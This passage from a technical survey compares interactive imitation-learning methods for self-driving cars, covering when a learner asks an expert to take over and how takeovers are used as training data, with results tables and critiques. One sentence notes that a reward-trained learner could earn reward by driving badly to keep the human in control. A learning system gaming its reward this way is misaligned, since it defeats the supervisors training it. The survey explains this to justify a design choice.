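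One plausible explanation is that, as a long takeover goes on, the expert brings the car back to where she would normally drive, so the later part is just another demonstration. Another is specific to HACO, which penalises the learner only at the first step of each takeover. Long, rare takeovers therefore produce fewer penalties to learn from, and a method without this rule might be less affected.

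The evidence is also weak, because it compares a single run with one human subject to an average over three runs. Frequency and length changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The result shows that we can't safely assume fewer takeovers are always better, but it doesn't establish that more frequent takeovers are better in general. At the other extreme, constant switching makes it hard for a person to steer naturally, which *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) attributes to oscillations in the system.

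### Early and late takeovers

The timing of a takeover affects both kinds of value. Suppose the learner drifts towards the kerb 100 times and would steer back on its own 95 times. An expert who takes over at the first sign of drift prevents five collisions but interrupts 95 recoveries. The log contains 100 takeovers that all look alike, and the expert never finds out that the learner would usually have recovered.

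Early takeovers teach the learner not to drift, but they also leave the training data without demonstrations of how to return from near the kerb, because the car never gets that close. If a gust of wind pushes the car there during an unassisted test, the learner faces the same distribution shift that takeovers were meant to correct.

Waiting longer to take over reveals more about the learner, but it increases the risk and makes the record harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that people react some time after the faulty action, when the learner may already be correcting it. If the computer labels whatever the learner was doing at the moment of takeover as the mistake, it will then mislabel the correction.

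How long an expert can wait before taking over depends on how long the error stays recoverable. On an empty road at low speed, that may be several seconds, while beside a row of cones at 80 km/h it may be less than her reaction time. In a simulator, researchers can save the state at the moment of takeover, record her correction, and then restart from the same point with the learner in control to see whether it would have recovered.

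## How a vehicle decides to ask for help

A robot-gated scheme needs a rule for starting a takeover, called the trigger, and a rule for ending it. The trigger is harder to design because the software has only the current sensor readings and whatever it has learned from earlier drives. Once the expert is driving, the software can also compare her actions with what the learner would have done.

### Predicting a difference from the expert

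*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which adds a small second network to the driving network. The second network predicts whether the driving network's steering differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. If it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives. The software repeats the check at every step and returns control to the driving network once the second network no longer predicts a larger difference.

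To train this gate, Zhang and Cho compared the learner's steering with the expert's in situations where they knew how the expert had steered. They counted a situation as unsafe if the squared difference was above 0.0025, which corresponds to an error of more than 0.05 on their steering scale from −1 to 1. About a fifth of the first training examples exceeded this threshold.

SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator with highway lanes and other cars. The expert was a program that read the other cars' positions directly. With the gate in place, a learner trained only by behaviour cloning drove the test tracks perfectly, and the expert had control 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of collecting data and retraining, the learner also drove perfectly alone. It improved much faster than a learner trained with DAgger on the same number of examples. DAgger's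 examples were a random selection from everything the car met, while SafeDAgger kept only the steps that the gate had flagged.

The gate does not account for braking. If a car has stopped ahead and the expert would brake without steering, a learner that drives straight into it has a steering error of zero. The fixed threshold is also a poor measure of danger, since an error of 0.05 may be harmless on an empty road but serious beside a lorry.

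The gate also gives little warning. In one additional run, Zhang and Cho trained it to predict deviations one second ahead and saw a similar trend. One second may be enough for a driver who is already watching, but not for someone doing other work.

### Disagreement among copies

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) instead used the learner's uncertainty, estimated by training several copies of the driving network for the same task and comparing their answers. The copies give similar answers where the training data make clear what to do, but their answers differ more in unfamiliar situations.

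Suppose five copies propose steering values of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. Their variance, the average squared distance from their mean, is 0.00004. If they propose −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the variance is about 0.054. With a threshold of 0.001, which Cai and colleagues later used for this method in MetaDrive, the car would ask for help only in the second case.

Menda and colleagues call this the doubt rule. Their full method also requires the copies' average action to be close to the expert's. As *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains, the expert then has to provide an action at every step, so the full method does not reduce monitoring. Cai and colleagues' version for robot-gated driving starts a takeover based on variance alone and uses the difference from the expert's action only to decide when to end it.

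Doubt indicates danger only if unfamiliar situations tend to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues argue that they do, because experts avoid danger and so rarely record data near it. They tested the idea in two simulations, neither of which involved driving. In the first, which used a pendulum, each rule let the learner act in the same share of possible situations. The doubt rule kept the learner close to situations in the training data, while a rule that only compared actions also let it act in scattered and often dangerous situations where it agreed with the expert by chance. In the second, which used a running figure, the doubt rule produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training.

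The argument fails where even a good driver has to pass close to danger. After a few hundred recorded drives past a row of cones, the copies may agree closely even though a small error would still make the vehicle hit a cone. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that the doubt rule allows errors of any size in sufficiently familiar situations.

### A separate rule for handing back control

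SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to request help and to return control, so control can switch back and forth when the predicted difference between the expert's and learner's actions hovers around it. In LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues kept the trigger but changed the stopping rule. During a takeover, the software compares the expert's real action with the learner's proposed one and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. For example, a car might request help at a predicted difference of 0.05 and resume driving only when the measured difference falls below 0.02.

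In a physical test, a robot arm had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric with help from a human. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger and 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's rule. LazyDAgger reduced the total number of switches of control from 53 to 21 but raised the number of human actions from 34 to 43. On one simulated walking task, its longer takeovers reduced the person's total burden only if each switch took more time than 7.6 actions.

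A better rule for stopping a takeover helps only if the takeover starts. In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the robot did not ask for help even though its action was far from the one the human would have chosen.

### Novelty and risk on a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, addressed the familiar but dangerous situations that the doubt rule misses. Their trigger fires if either of two estimates is too high. Novelty is the variance among copies of the learner. Risk is

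risk = 1 − estimated discounted probability that the learner reaches its goal

A second network makes this estimate from earlier attempts. "Discounted" means that success counts slightly less with each step needed to reach it. The takeover ends when the learner's action is close to the expert's and the risk is below the median for situations the learner has visited.

The supervisor chooses a budget, the share of steps at which the robot should request help. The software uses situations the learner has already visited to convert this budget into thresholds for novelty and risk. With a budget of 1%, it sets each threshold at the value that 1% of those situations exceed.

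In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Arms trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without assistance in 73 of 100 tests, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger, 24 for SafeDAgger and 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. Removing either novelty or risk from the trigger lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49.

Hoque and colleagues also measured how the requests affected a person's other work. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session and the participants found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with LazyDAgger.

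The budget doesn't limit how long the human stays in control. In the ring task, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, each near the 1% budget but almost 2% together. In successful training attempts, however, the human performed about 44 of every 104 actions, or 42%.

The risk measure also suits short tasks better than long drives. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Cai and colleagues used for this method in MetaDrive, a car that is certain to arrive in 50 steps has a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39, while one that is certain to arrive in 500 steps has a risk of 0.99. A distant destination raises the measured risk much as a dangerous road does, so a long drive would need nearer goals, such as the next junction.

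### AIM: learning from the expert's corrections

Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) uses recorded differences between learner and expert to learn when to ask for help. Cai and colleagues train a network, called a proxy Q-function, that takes a situation and an action and outputs a number. A higher number should mean that an expert would be more likely to intervene.

The labels come from situations in which the expert has driven. The expert's own action gets −1. The learner's current action in the same situation gets +1 if its squared difference from the expert's exceeds a tolerance ε, and no label otherwise. In symbols, training minimises

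labelling loss = average of (Q(s, e) + 1)² + average of d × (Q(s, a) − 1)²

where s is the situation, e the expert's action and a the learner's. The switch d is 1 if the two actions differ by more than the tolerance and 0 if they don't.

These labels cover only places where the expert has been in control. A second term, the temporal-difference loss, spreads the values to other situations:

temporal-difference loss = average of (Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′))²

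Here a is the action the car carried out, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum is over every possible next action a′. The discount γ is 0.99.

Suppose the learner keeps driving towards the cones when the expert would change lanes, and that action has a value of +1. The second term then pulls the value one step earlier towards 0.99, and the value twenty steps earlier towards about 0.82. The car can therefore ask for help before it makes the mistake. The maximum bases the warning on the worst possible next action, even if the learner would choose a better one.

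Once the learner imitates the lane change, d becomes 0. The +1 label disappears and the −1 label remains, so the value of the learner's action falls. This drop is AIM's main advantage over the doubt rule, which responds to how much the copies disagree rather than directly to whether the learner is still wrong.

The full procedure is:

1. The expert supervises the first two drives and intervenes when the learner's action differs too much from her own.
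2. The software trains the proxy Q-function and sets ε to the average squared difference between learner and expert in the expert's data.
3. It computes the values of the learner's current actions in all the situations stored from the learner's own driving. The threshold β is the value that a share δ of them exceeds.
4. The learner drives and requests help when the value of its action is above β.
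5. The expert drives until the squared difference between the two actions is no larger than ε.
6. The learner trains on the expert's actions, the proxy Q-function trains on the new data, and the software recalculates β.

Cai and colleagues chose δ = 0.05 to balance safety during training against the cost of takeovers.

Every error above the tolerance gets the same +1. AIM therefore estimates one factor in teaching value, how likely the learner is to err, but not another, how serious the error's consequences would be.

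### Does the threshold fix the number of requests?

Cai and colleagues argue that AIM asks for help less often as the learner improves because its Q-values fall. The threshold, β, does not produce this effect by itself, because each recalculation leaves about 5% of the stored situations above it, however well the learner drives. If all the values fell by 0.5, the recalculated β would also be 0.5 lower, and the same situations would still exceed it.

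The share of steps that trigger a request on a new drive can still change, because the stored situations include many from early in training. If the learner now gets into fewer difficult situations, fewer than 5% of its new steps will exceed the threshold, but more will on a harder road. Takeovers can also become shorter as the learner's actions move closer to the expert's, because the published algorithm sets ε only once.

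On a simple test road with cones and a roadblock but no traffic, a vehicle trained with AIM requested help only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps, and not at all after 4,000. With ThriftyDAgger, the vehicle requested help almost continuously along the straight part of the road during the first 2,000 steps, and was still requesting it near the obstacles after 4,000.

As with ThriftyDAgger, the share of steps that start a request is much smaller than the share the expert drives. In the main MetaDrive test, AIM's expert drove 24% of all steps. If 5% of the learner's 5,800 steps had started a takeover, the expert would have taken over 290 times, for an average of between six and seven steps, or about two-thirds of a second. This is a rough estimate, but with takeovers that short, a human expert would spend far more time taking and handing back control than driving.

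### AIM's results in MetaDrive

In the main test, which had a budget of 2,000 expert-involved steps, a neural network trained for 20 million steps stood in for the human expert. Cai and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each resulting learner alone on 50 drives, using maps it had not trained on.

| Driver | Share of drives completed successfully | Average share of route completed |
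|---|---|---|
| Expert network | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| AIM | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.33 | 0.62 |

AIM almost matched its expert, although that expert failed about one drive in six. The results come from the best saved version of each learner, which probably makes them somewhat optimistic. EnsembleDAgger's success rate and average route completion also look inconsistent. If 60% of drives reached the destination, the average share of the route completed should be at least about 60%, so the two figures may come from different versions of the learner.

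In their abstract, Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. By the end of the test, the expert had driven nearly as many steps for AIM as for ThriftyDAgger, so the improvement at that point was in success rather than effort. AIM's overall intervention rate was slightly higher than ThriftyDAgger's 21%, but it asked for help less often than both of the other robot-gated methods during the first 4,000 steps of training.

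To see whether AIM asked for help in the right places, Cai and colleagues looked at safety-critical states, those in which the size of the expert's action, √(steering² + acceleration²), exceeded 0.5. The deviation ratio is the share of these states in which the learner's action differs from the expert's by more than the tolerance. It fell faster with AIM than with EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, and after 5,000 steps it was close to that of the human-gated PVP.

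The definition is meant to capture sharp turns and sudden braking, but it also includes strong acceleration on an empty road. It leaves out situations where the correct action is gentle and any other would be dangerous, such as holding the lane between a lorry and a barrier. The ratio therefore measures agreement with the expert's forceful actions better than it measures safety.

In an ablation, removing the temporal-difference term lowered AIM's success rate from 0.82 to 0.57, about the same as its rivals' rates. When Cai and colleagues used the +1 and −1 labels as rewards instead of direct Q-values, the success rate was 0.61. Anticipating later disagreement seems to account for most of AIM's advantage in this test.

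The researchers also tested the requested data separately. They discarded everything from the two supervised drives and trained new learners by behaviour cloning on the remaining expert actions. These learners' success rates almost matched those of learners trained the same way on PVP's data. This suggests that AIM's requests produced examples about as informative as those from an expert who watches continuously. But that expert was also a network, which intervened when two actions differed too much. AIM learned to imitate that rule, and a human who intervenes because a cyclist looks unsteady may be harder to imitate.

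### SAGE: predicted danger and surprise

AIM needs examples of the expert's actions to recognise trouble. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, instead train a set of models to predict what will happen next. Their method is called SAGE, for self-aware guided exploration. From the current situation and a proposed action, the models predict the next situation and the probability of a safety violation, such as a collision. SAGE combines this probability with the models' uncertainty into a number called fear:

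fear = w × predicted cost + (1 − w) × uncertainty

The weight w is between 0 and 1. SAGE can also run the models forward for several steps to detect danger that takes longer to develop.

The car requests help when fear exceeds a threshold that changes with "curiosity", the distance between the next situation the models predicted and the one that actually followed:

threshold = highest − r × (highest − lowest)

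Here r is curiosity rescaled using its recent average. Suppose the threshold ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and fear is 0.4. On a familiar road with r = 0.1, the threshold is 0.56, so fear is below it and the learner keeps driving. If the models have just made a large error and r is 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.28 and the expert takes over. The expert keeps control for a short fixed period to prevent rapid switching. This period may end before the danger has passed.

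The software needs the real outcome to calculate surprise, so surprise can only help after something unexpected has happened. SAGE's uncertainty term also has a limitation, because it averages the spread that each model predicts around its own forecast but does not measure how far apart the forecasts are. If one model confidently predicts that a van will stop and another that it will pull out, the average spread may still be low.

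To test adaptation, Hu and colleagues trained a simulated car on one long route for 1,000 episodes and then moved it to another for 500. The second route had different road shapes and traffic, including buses and emergency vehicles. Average fear and takeovers rose immediately after the change, then declined as the car adapted. Its success rate dropped less and recovered faster than the success rates of two methods without an expert. The learner controlled only acceleration, while the simulator handled lane changes.

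They also trained cars on traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded drives. An adversarial version of each scene made the surrounding vehicles behave more dangerously, for instance by cutting in sharply. The comparison included SAC, a standard method that learns by trial and error from a reward, and FNI-RL, which also learns to predict danger. These are the results on 100 test scenes:

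| Method | Collisions, normal scenes | Collisions, adversarial scenes | Success, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

It is unclear how much the gate contributed to the large fall in collisions, from 43.8% to 13.2%, because SAGE's learner also had an expert to copy during training, and its training penalised fear directly. A more informative comparison would give the same expert to a learner with a different trigger, but the driving tests did not include one.

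The driving experts were trained policies, as in the AIM experiments. For the route test, Hu and colleagues had already trained a separate expert on each route, so the car could get help from the one trained on the new route. In a CARLA test where a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked truck, the expert had learned from human demonstrations and corrections, but no human responded to the car's requests.

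Indoor tests on a small wheeled robot compared SAGE with HG-DAgger, another method that learns from an expert. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, and HG-DAgger in 70. In one task, the expert stopped abruptly for a moving obstacle, while the trained robot learned to drive round behind it. This shows that a learner can improve on its expert's response, at least when it also learns from rewards.

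### When the learner is confidently wrong

All of these triggers can miss a confident error, which is a mistake the system makes without detecting any warning sign. Suppose the training data contain many roadside cones that the car could safely ignore and hardly any that close a lane. Every copy of the learner may then keep the car heading towards a closed lane. Because the copies agree, their variance is close to zero, and the doubt rule does not trigger a request for help.

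Adding a second network may not solve this. SafeDAgger's gate takes its input from one of the driving network's internal layers. If that layer doesn't distinguish cones on the verge from cones in the lane, the gate can't either. Training a separate agent to supervise the learner avoids this dependence, but the supervisor may still have the same blind spot if it learns from the same drives.

Cai and colleagues describe a case in MetaDrive where a car ahead suddenly turned right. The expert judged it necessary to intervene, but the variance among the copies did not indicate this.

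Missed requests also leave gaps in the data for the next round of training, because AIM's labels come only from situations where the expert has driven. If the gate never triggers a request at a certain kind of junction, the expert provides no action there, and the proxy Q-function gets no direct evidence that the learner is wrong. The temporal-difference term can carry a warning back from later situations, but only if the expert has driven in those. AIM's loss also has no term for collisions, so a crash without a request adds no warning of its own. SAGE does learn from collisions, but discovering a blind spot this way is acceptable only in a simulator and dangerous on a road. Hu and colleagues also warn that damaged sensors or very unusual scenes may distort the fear signal and delay a request.

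Limiting how often a vehicle asks for help does not limit how often it fails to ask when it should. For example, a learner might be about to make a serious mistake at 200 of 100,000 driving steps. A gate that flags 5% of steps makes 5,000 requests, whether those requests cover 190 of the mistakes or only 20. For the same reason, a falling number of requests is weak evidence of better driving.

Engineers could instead set the threshold to catch a chosen share of known mistakes. If they have 1,000 recorded mistakes and want to catch 95%, they would lower the threshold until the gate flags 950. The car might then ask for help far more often than its supervisor would like, and the 95% catch rate would apply only to new mistakes that resemble the recorded ones.

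An expert can estimate how often the car still misses serious mistakes by reviewing randomly chosen steps at which it did not ask for help. If she finds none in n steps, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 steps would rule out a rate above one in 1,000, but at ten steps a second that still allows a missed mistake every 100 seconds. Ruling out more than one an hour would take about 108,000 steps.

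## Learning when the human decides to take over

In a human-gated scheme, a takeover provides more information than the person's steering alone. She takes control when she stops trusting the learner and gives it back when she trusts the learner again. Between takeovers, the learner drives in a way she is willing to accept. Newer methods use more of this information, but they also depend more on the person behaving consistently.

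### HG-DAgger and the doubt threshold

HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2019, trains only on the expert's actions and discards everything the learner did alone. At the start of each takeover, the software also records the learner's doubt, which it measures, as EnsembleDAgger does, by the disagreement among several copies of the learner. If v₁ is the variance of their steering commands and v₂ the variance of their speed commands, then

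doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

The safety threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, when the learner is closest to its final version. After 40 takeovers, for example, it is the average doubt over the last ten.

To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the trained learner near simulated obstacles. It had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started from positions with doubt below the threshold, and 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures when it started from positions with doubt above it. They used the threshold only to assess the learner, but suggest that a car could later use it to switch to a more cautious controller.

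A supervisor who tends to take over late could make the threshold too high, because the learner may already be in an unfamiliar situation when its doubt is recorded. On maps of the area around the car, a threshold three times as high marked dangerous places as safe.

The researchers ran the real-vehicle test with an MG-GS car on a two-lane road. The parked cars it had to avoid existed only in software. One person could see them on a display and drove with a second steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver monitored the real car. All three methods began with 10,000 recorded expert steps and added at most 2,000 more in each of five further rounds. In the final test, behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither.

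The published rates imply that cloning and DAgger were each tested over about one kilometre. If HG-DAgger was tested over the same distance, its true collision rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as three per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a sign that the method deserves more testing on real roads.

### Inaction as approval

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) also learns from the stretches in which the human did nothing. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), assume that a human has some idea of "good enough" driving and takes over as soon as the learner falls short of it. They train a function Q that gives each action a cost, and they sort the recorded steps into three groups:

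- Learner steps well before a takeover, or in drives without one, are good enough, so Q should be at most 0.
- Learner steps just before a takeover are bad, so Q should be above 0.
- During a takeover, Q should be lower for the expert's action than for any alternative.

Training penalises each violation by its size. For example, a bad step with a cost of −0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss. The learner then chooses the action with the lowest cost.

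Spencer and colleagues also show that a learner can imitate recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them, so copying takeovers may not be enough.

The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner without hitting the walls. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The table shows how much driving each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how jerkily it steered at the end of training.

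| Driver | Steps driven by the expert | Steps in total | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 |

Behaviour cloning still hadn't achieved this after 1,680 expert steps. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with less help than EIL and stayed slightly further from obstacles, but it weaved from side to side because its data was largely abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted. In simulation, where a program acted as the expert, EIL needed the fewest expert steps as well.

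The researchers varied how readily the simulated expert intervened. The learner did best at an intermediate setting. An expert that took over too readily kept the learner out of situations it could have learned from, and one that rarely took over gave it too few corrections.

### Giving takeovers more weight

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) trains on the learner's own driving as well as the human takeovers, but gives the takeovers more weight. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, store the two kinds of data separately and draw equal numbers of examples from each during training. If the human drove 10% of the steps, each human step counts nine times as much as each learner step.

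Training on the learner's own steps keeps the next version from changing too much. Without them, retraining on a few corrections may fix some errors but alter the driving elsewhere and introduce new ones. However, IWR also trains the next version to copy the learner's mistakes just before a takeover, which EIL would label as bad.

Three people used IWR to teach a simulated robot arm to put a pod into a coffee machine. The arm succeeded in 87.5% of tests, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger and 64.9% for training on full demonstrations. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied IWR to the data collected with HG-DAgger, the arm still succeeded in 85.6% of tests, so the advantage came mainly from how IWR used the data.

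They point out that staying on a road requires less precision than inserting a pod, so the benefit might not have carried over to cars. But IWR also beat HG-DAgger in the later driving comparisons that included both.

### PVP: spreading the human's judgement

HG-DAgger and IWR learn from each step separately. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) also uses the order of the steps. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe the following procedure:

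1. The learner drives while the human watches. The computer stores each situation, the learner's action and the situation that followed.
2. The human presses a button to take over. The car carries out her actions, while the computer also records what the learner would have done.
3. For every step of the takeover, training pulls the value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the learner's overruled action towards −1.
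4. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to driving without labels.
5. The learner adjusts its policy to choose actions with high values, and the process continues as it drives.

In symbols, for a situation s, human action h and learner action a, the labels contribute

labelling loss = average of (Q(s, h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a) + 1)²

The temporal-difference term and its discount of 0.99 are the same as in AIM, the robot-gated method. As in IWR, each training batch contains equal amounts of takeover and learner data, so thousands of ordinary steps don't outweigh brief corrections.

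PVP uses the opposite signs to AIM. Suppose the learner drifts towards a row of cones and the human takes over at step 10. Her lane change gets +1 and the learner's action gets −1. The value of the learner's drift at step 9 is updated from the best action available at step 10, which is her lane change, so it is pulled towards 0.99. The positive value spreads to earlier steps, but the −1 stays at the takeover. In AIM, a higher number means trouble, so the warning spreads to earlier steps instead. PVP therefore teaches the learner little about what it did wrong before a late takeover.

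Peng and colleagues found that the learner learned nothing when it was given rewards of +1 and −1 instead. To learn from a reward, the learner needs to know what happened after its action. During a takeover, the car never carries out the learner's action, so only the human's action can earn a reward. The learner can then collect rewards by driving badly enough to keep the human in control.

### PVP with human drivers

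Five students with driving licences took part in the PVP experiments. In MetaDrive, they supervised the car from a keyboard and then let it drive alone on new roads.

| Method | Steps driven by the human | Steps in the whole run | Crashes during training | Success in unassisted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 13.9% |
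| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | about 77 | 85.7% |

PVP required much less human driving than HG-DAgger or IWR, but the car crashed more often during training. Training at ten steps a second also required someone to watch for over an hour. When the human used a gamepad instead of a keyboard, they drove only 7,400 steps, and the trained car succeeded in 92% of tests.

In CARLA, PVP had the best success rate, 73% compared with 60% for IWR, but people drove more steps for PVP (6,600) than for IWR (5,700). In the ablations, removing the temporal-difference term lowered success in MetaDrive from 85.7% to 22%, and mixing all the data in one pool lowered success in CARLA from 73% to 33%.

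The participants also rated how relaxed they felt from 1 to 5, with 5 the most relaxed. PVP scored 4.7, IWR 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3. People found it tiring to monitor learners whose actions varied randomly, whereas PVP's learner always chooses the same action in the same situation. The differences between methods are large, but the researchers ran most of the human-supervised alternatives only once, and HACO had reached 83% in its own earlier MetaDrive study.

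### Showing the human what comes next

In PVP, the human has to guess where the car is heading. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, instead display the car's predicted path. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

1. Once a second, the simulator predicts the next ten steps, assuming that the car repeats its current steering and acceleration. The path appears on the screen as a row of dots.
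2. The human takes over for those ten steps if the path leads to a crash or other unwanted driving.
3. At each step of the takeover, the computer stores the human's action as an example to copy.
4. It also predicts where the learner's action would have taken the car over the next L steps. For the current situation and each predicted one, it records that the human's action is preferable to the learner's.
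5. The learner trains on both the examples and the preferences.

With L = 4, a one-second takeover produces ten examples to copy and 50 preferences. The loss for one preference is

preference loss = −log σ(β log π(h | s) − β log π(a | s))

Here π(h | s) is the probability that the learner gives to the human's action in situation s, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to its own original action. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss is 0.69 if both actions are equally probable and 0.58 if the human's action is ten times as probable.

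The preferences help fill the gap that early takeovers leave in the training data, because they cover dangerous situations the car never reached. The human's current steering may not be exactly right four steps later, but it is probably better than continuing towards the obstacle. This may explain why comparing the two actions achieved a success rate of 81%, while copying the human's action in the predicted situations achieved 36%.

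In MetaDrive, the best value of L was 4, or 0.4 seconds. A smaller value covers too few dangerous situations, while a larger one applies the correction where it may no longer fit. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. The paper does not specify whether people or a policy supervised these runs.

The main comparisons used both kinds of expert. Five students supervised in one, and a trained driving policy in the other.

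| Expert | Method | Steps driven by the expert | Steps in the whole run | Success in unassisted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | PVP | 4,900 | 10,000 | 46% |
| Human | PPL | 2,900 | 10,000 | 76% |
| Trained policy | PVP | 2,500 | 10,000 | 56% |
| Trained policy | PPL | 1,200 | 6,000 | 80% |

PPL cut the number of steps human experts drove by 41%, but the experts still had to watch all 10,000. The run with a trained policy as the expert was 40% shorter, which would have saved monitoring time if a person had supervised it. Cai and colleagues say the display reduces mental effort, but they report no workload ratings. PPL's lead may shrink with longer training, since these runs were short and PVP reached 86% after 40,000 steps in its own study.

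All the tests were in simulation, where the software can predict the path precisely. A simple model that treated all other traffic as stationary worked nearly as well, with a success rate of 78% compared with 81%. People may still trust a displayed path too much if another car is about to move into it.

### A test on campus roads

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a real vehicle with H-DSAC, a version of PVP. H-DSAC estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number, which helps prevent the learner from overrating actions. In MetaDrive, H-DSAC succeeded in 83% of tests and PVP in 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

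The unmanned ground vehicle had lidar, radar and a camera, and it drove among pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Tianjin University campus. Other software detected the obstacles and converted them into 240 distance readings, so the learner didn't have to interpret camera images. A human could take over with the steering wheel, the pedals or a button.

The learner started with random behaviour and trained on one route for 100,000 steps. Li and colleagues say this took about two hours, but at the stated ten steps a second it would take nearly 2.8 hours. Takeovers were frequent during the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle met more complex traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route without help.

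In the tests, the vehicle completed the training route, steering around one pedestrian and stopping for another. On a route it had not trained on, it passed an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. This shows that people can train a working policy on a real road in an afternoon. But Li and colleagues do not report how many test drives they made or how other methods performed on the same roads, so the vehicle's reliability is unknown.

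### When the human is inconsistent

All of these methods rely on the human to take over at the right time, though a late takeover affects each of them differently.

| Method | What the human has to do | Effect of a late takeover |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | demonstrate good corrections | The learner sees recoveries but not how to avoid needing them. |
| EIL | take over as soon as driving is no longer good enough | Some faulty steps count as good. |
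| IWR | allow only driving that is worth copying | The learner copies more of its own faulty steps. |
| PVP | overrule bad actions promptly | Approval spreads to the steps that led to trouble. |
| PPL | give corrections that stay right for 0.4 seconds | The preferences cover the path ahead but not the earlier drift. |

Suppose a learner begins to drift 40 steps before the takeover. With a window of 15 steps, EIL labels the last 15 as bad and the other 25 as good, while HG-DAgger ignores all 40. Using more of the record can therefore make the result worse if the human reacts slowly.

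People vary a lot in when they intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of failing robot arms, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 46 metres. Drivers may be more alert than people watching videos, but they also have less time to decide.

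Delays may even grow as the learner improves. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that experts begin to trust the learner and wait to see whether it will recover. In their experiments, some experts took over too late to prevent a crash. Learners trained on late takeovers generally performed worse than those trained on prompt ones.

Their remedy is to ask the expert afterwards how much error she had tolerated before stepping in. Suppose she took over in one stretch of driving when the accumulated error passed 5, and let another continue when her limit was 3. The first stretch must have been worse, since its error was above 5 and the other's was at most 3. If she instead took over at a limit of 3 and let another stretch continue at a limit of 5, both errors could have been 4, so the comparison doesn't show which stretch was worse.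 From many such comparisons, the software learns a cost for each action and trains the learner to avoid high-cost actions, even where the expert never drove. In simulated driving, Zhu and colleagues found that this reduced crashes without making the learner worse at its task. The method works with rough estimates of the delay, but it assumes that the expert drives perfectly once she has control.

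Missed takeovers and poor corrections also affect safety during training. Peng and colleagues bound the share of steps with an unwanted action by

missed share + human error rate × intervention rate

If the human lets a wrong action through at 1% of all steps, drives 30% of the time, and makes a mistake at 2% of the steps she drives, the limit is 1% + 2% × 30% = 1.6%, of which inattention contributes 1% and bad driving 0.6%.

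Trained supervisors may come close to what these methods require, but ordinary drivers probably won't. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) warns that average drivers can't be expected to intervene consistently, which is a problem for learning from takeovers in production cars. One alternative is to rely less on the human's corrections. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that penalises the learner when a takeover begins, so the human's actions need not be nearly optimal. The human only has to recognise bad driving, but the timing of the takeover then matters even more.

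## Penalising the learner for being interrupted

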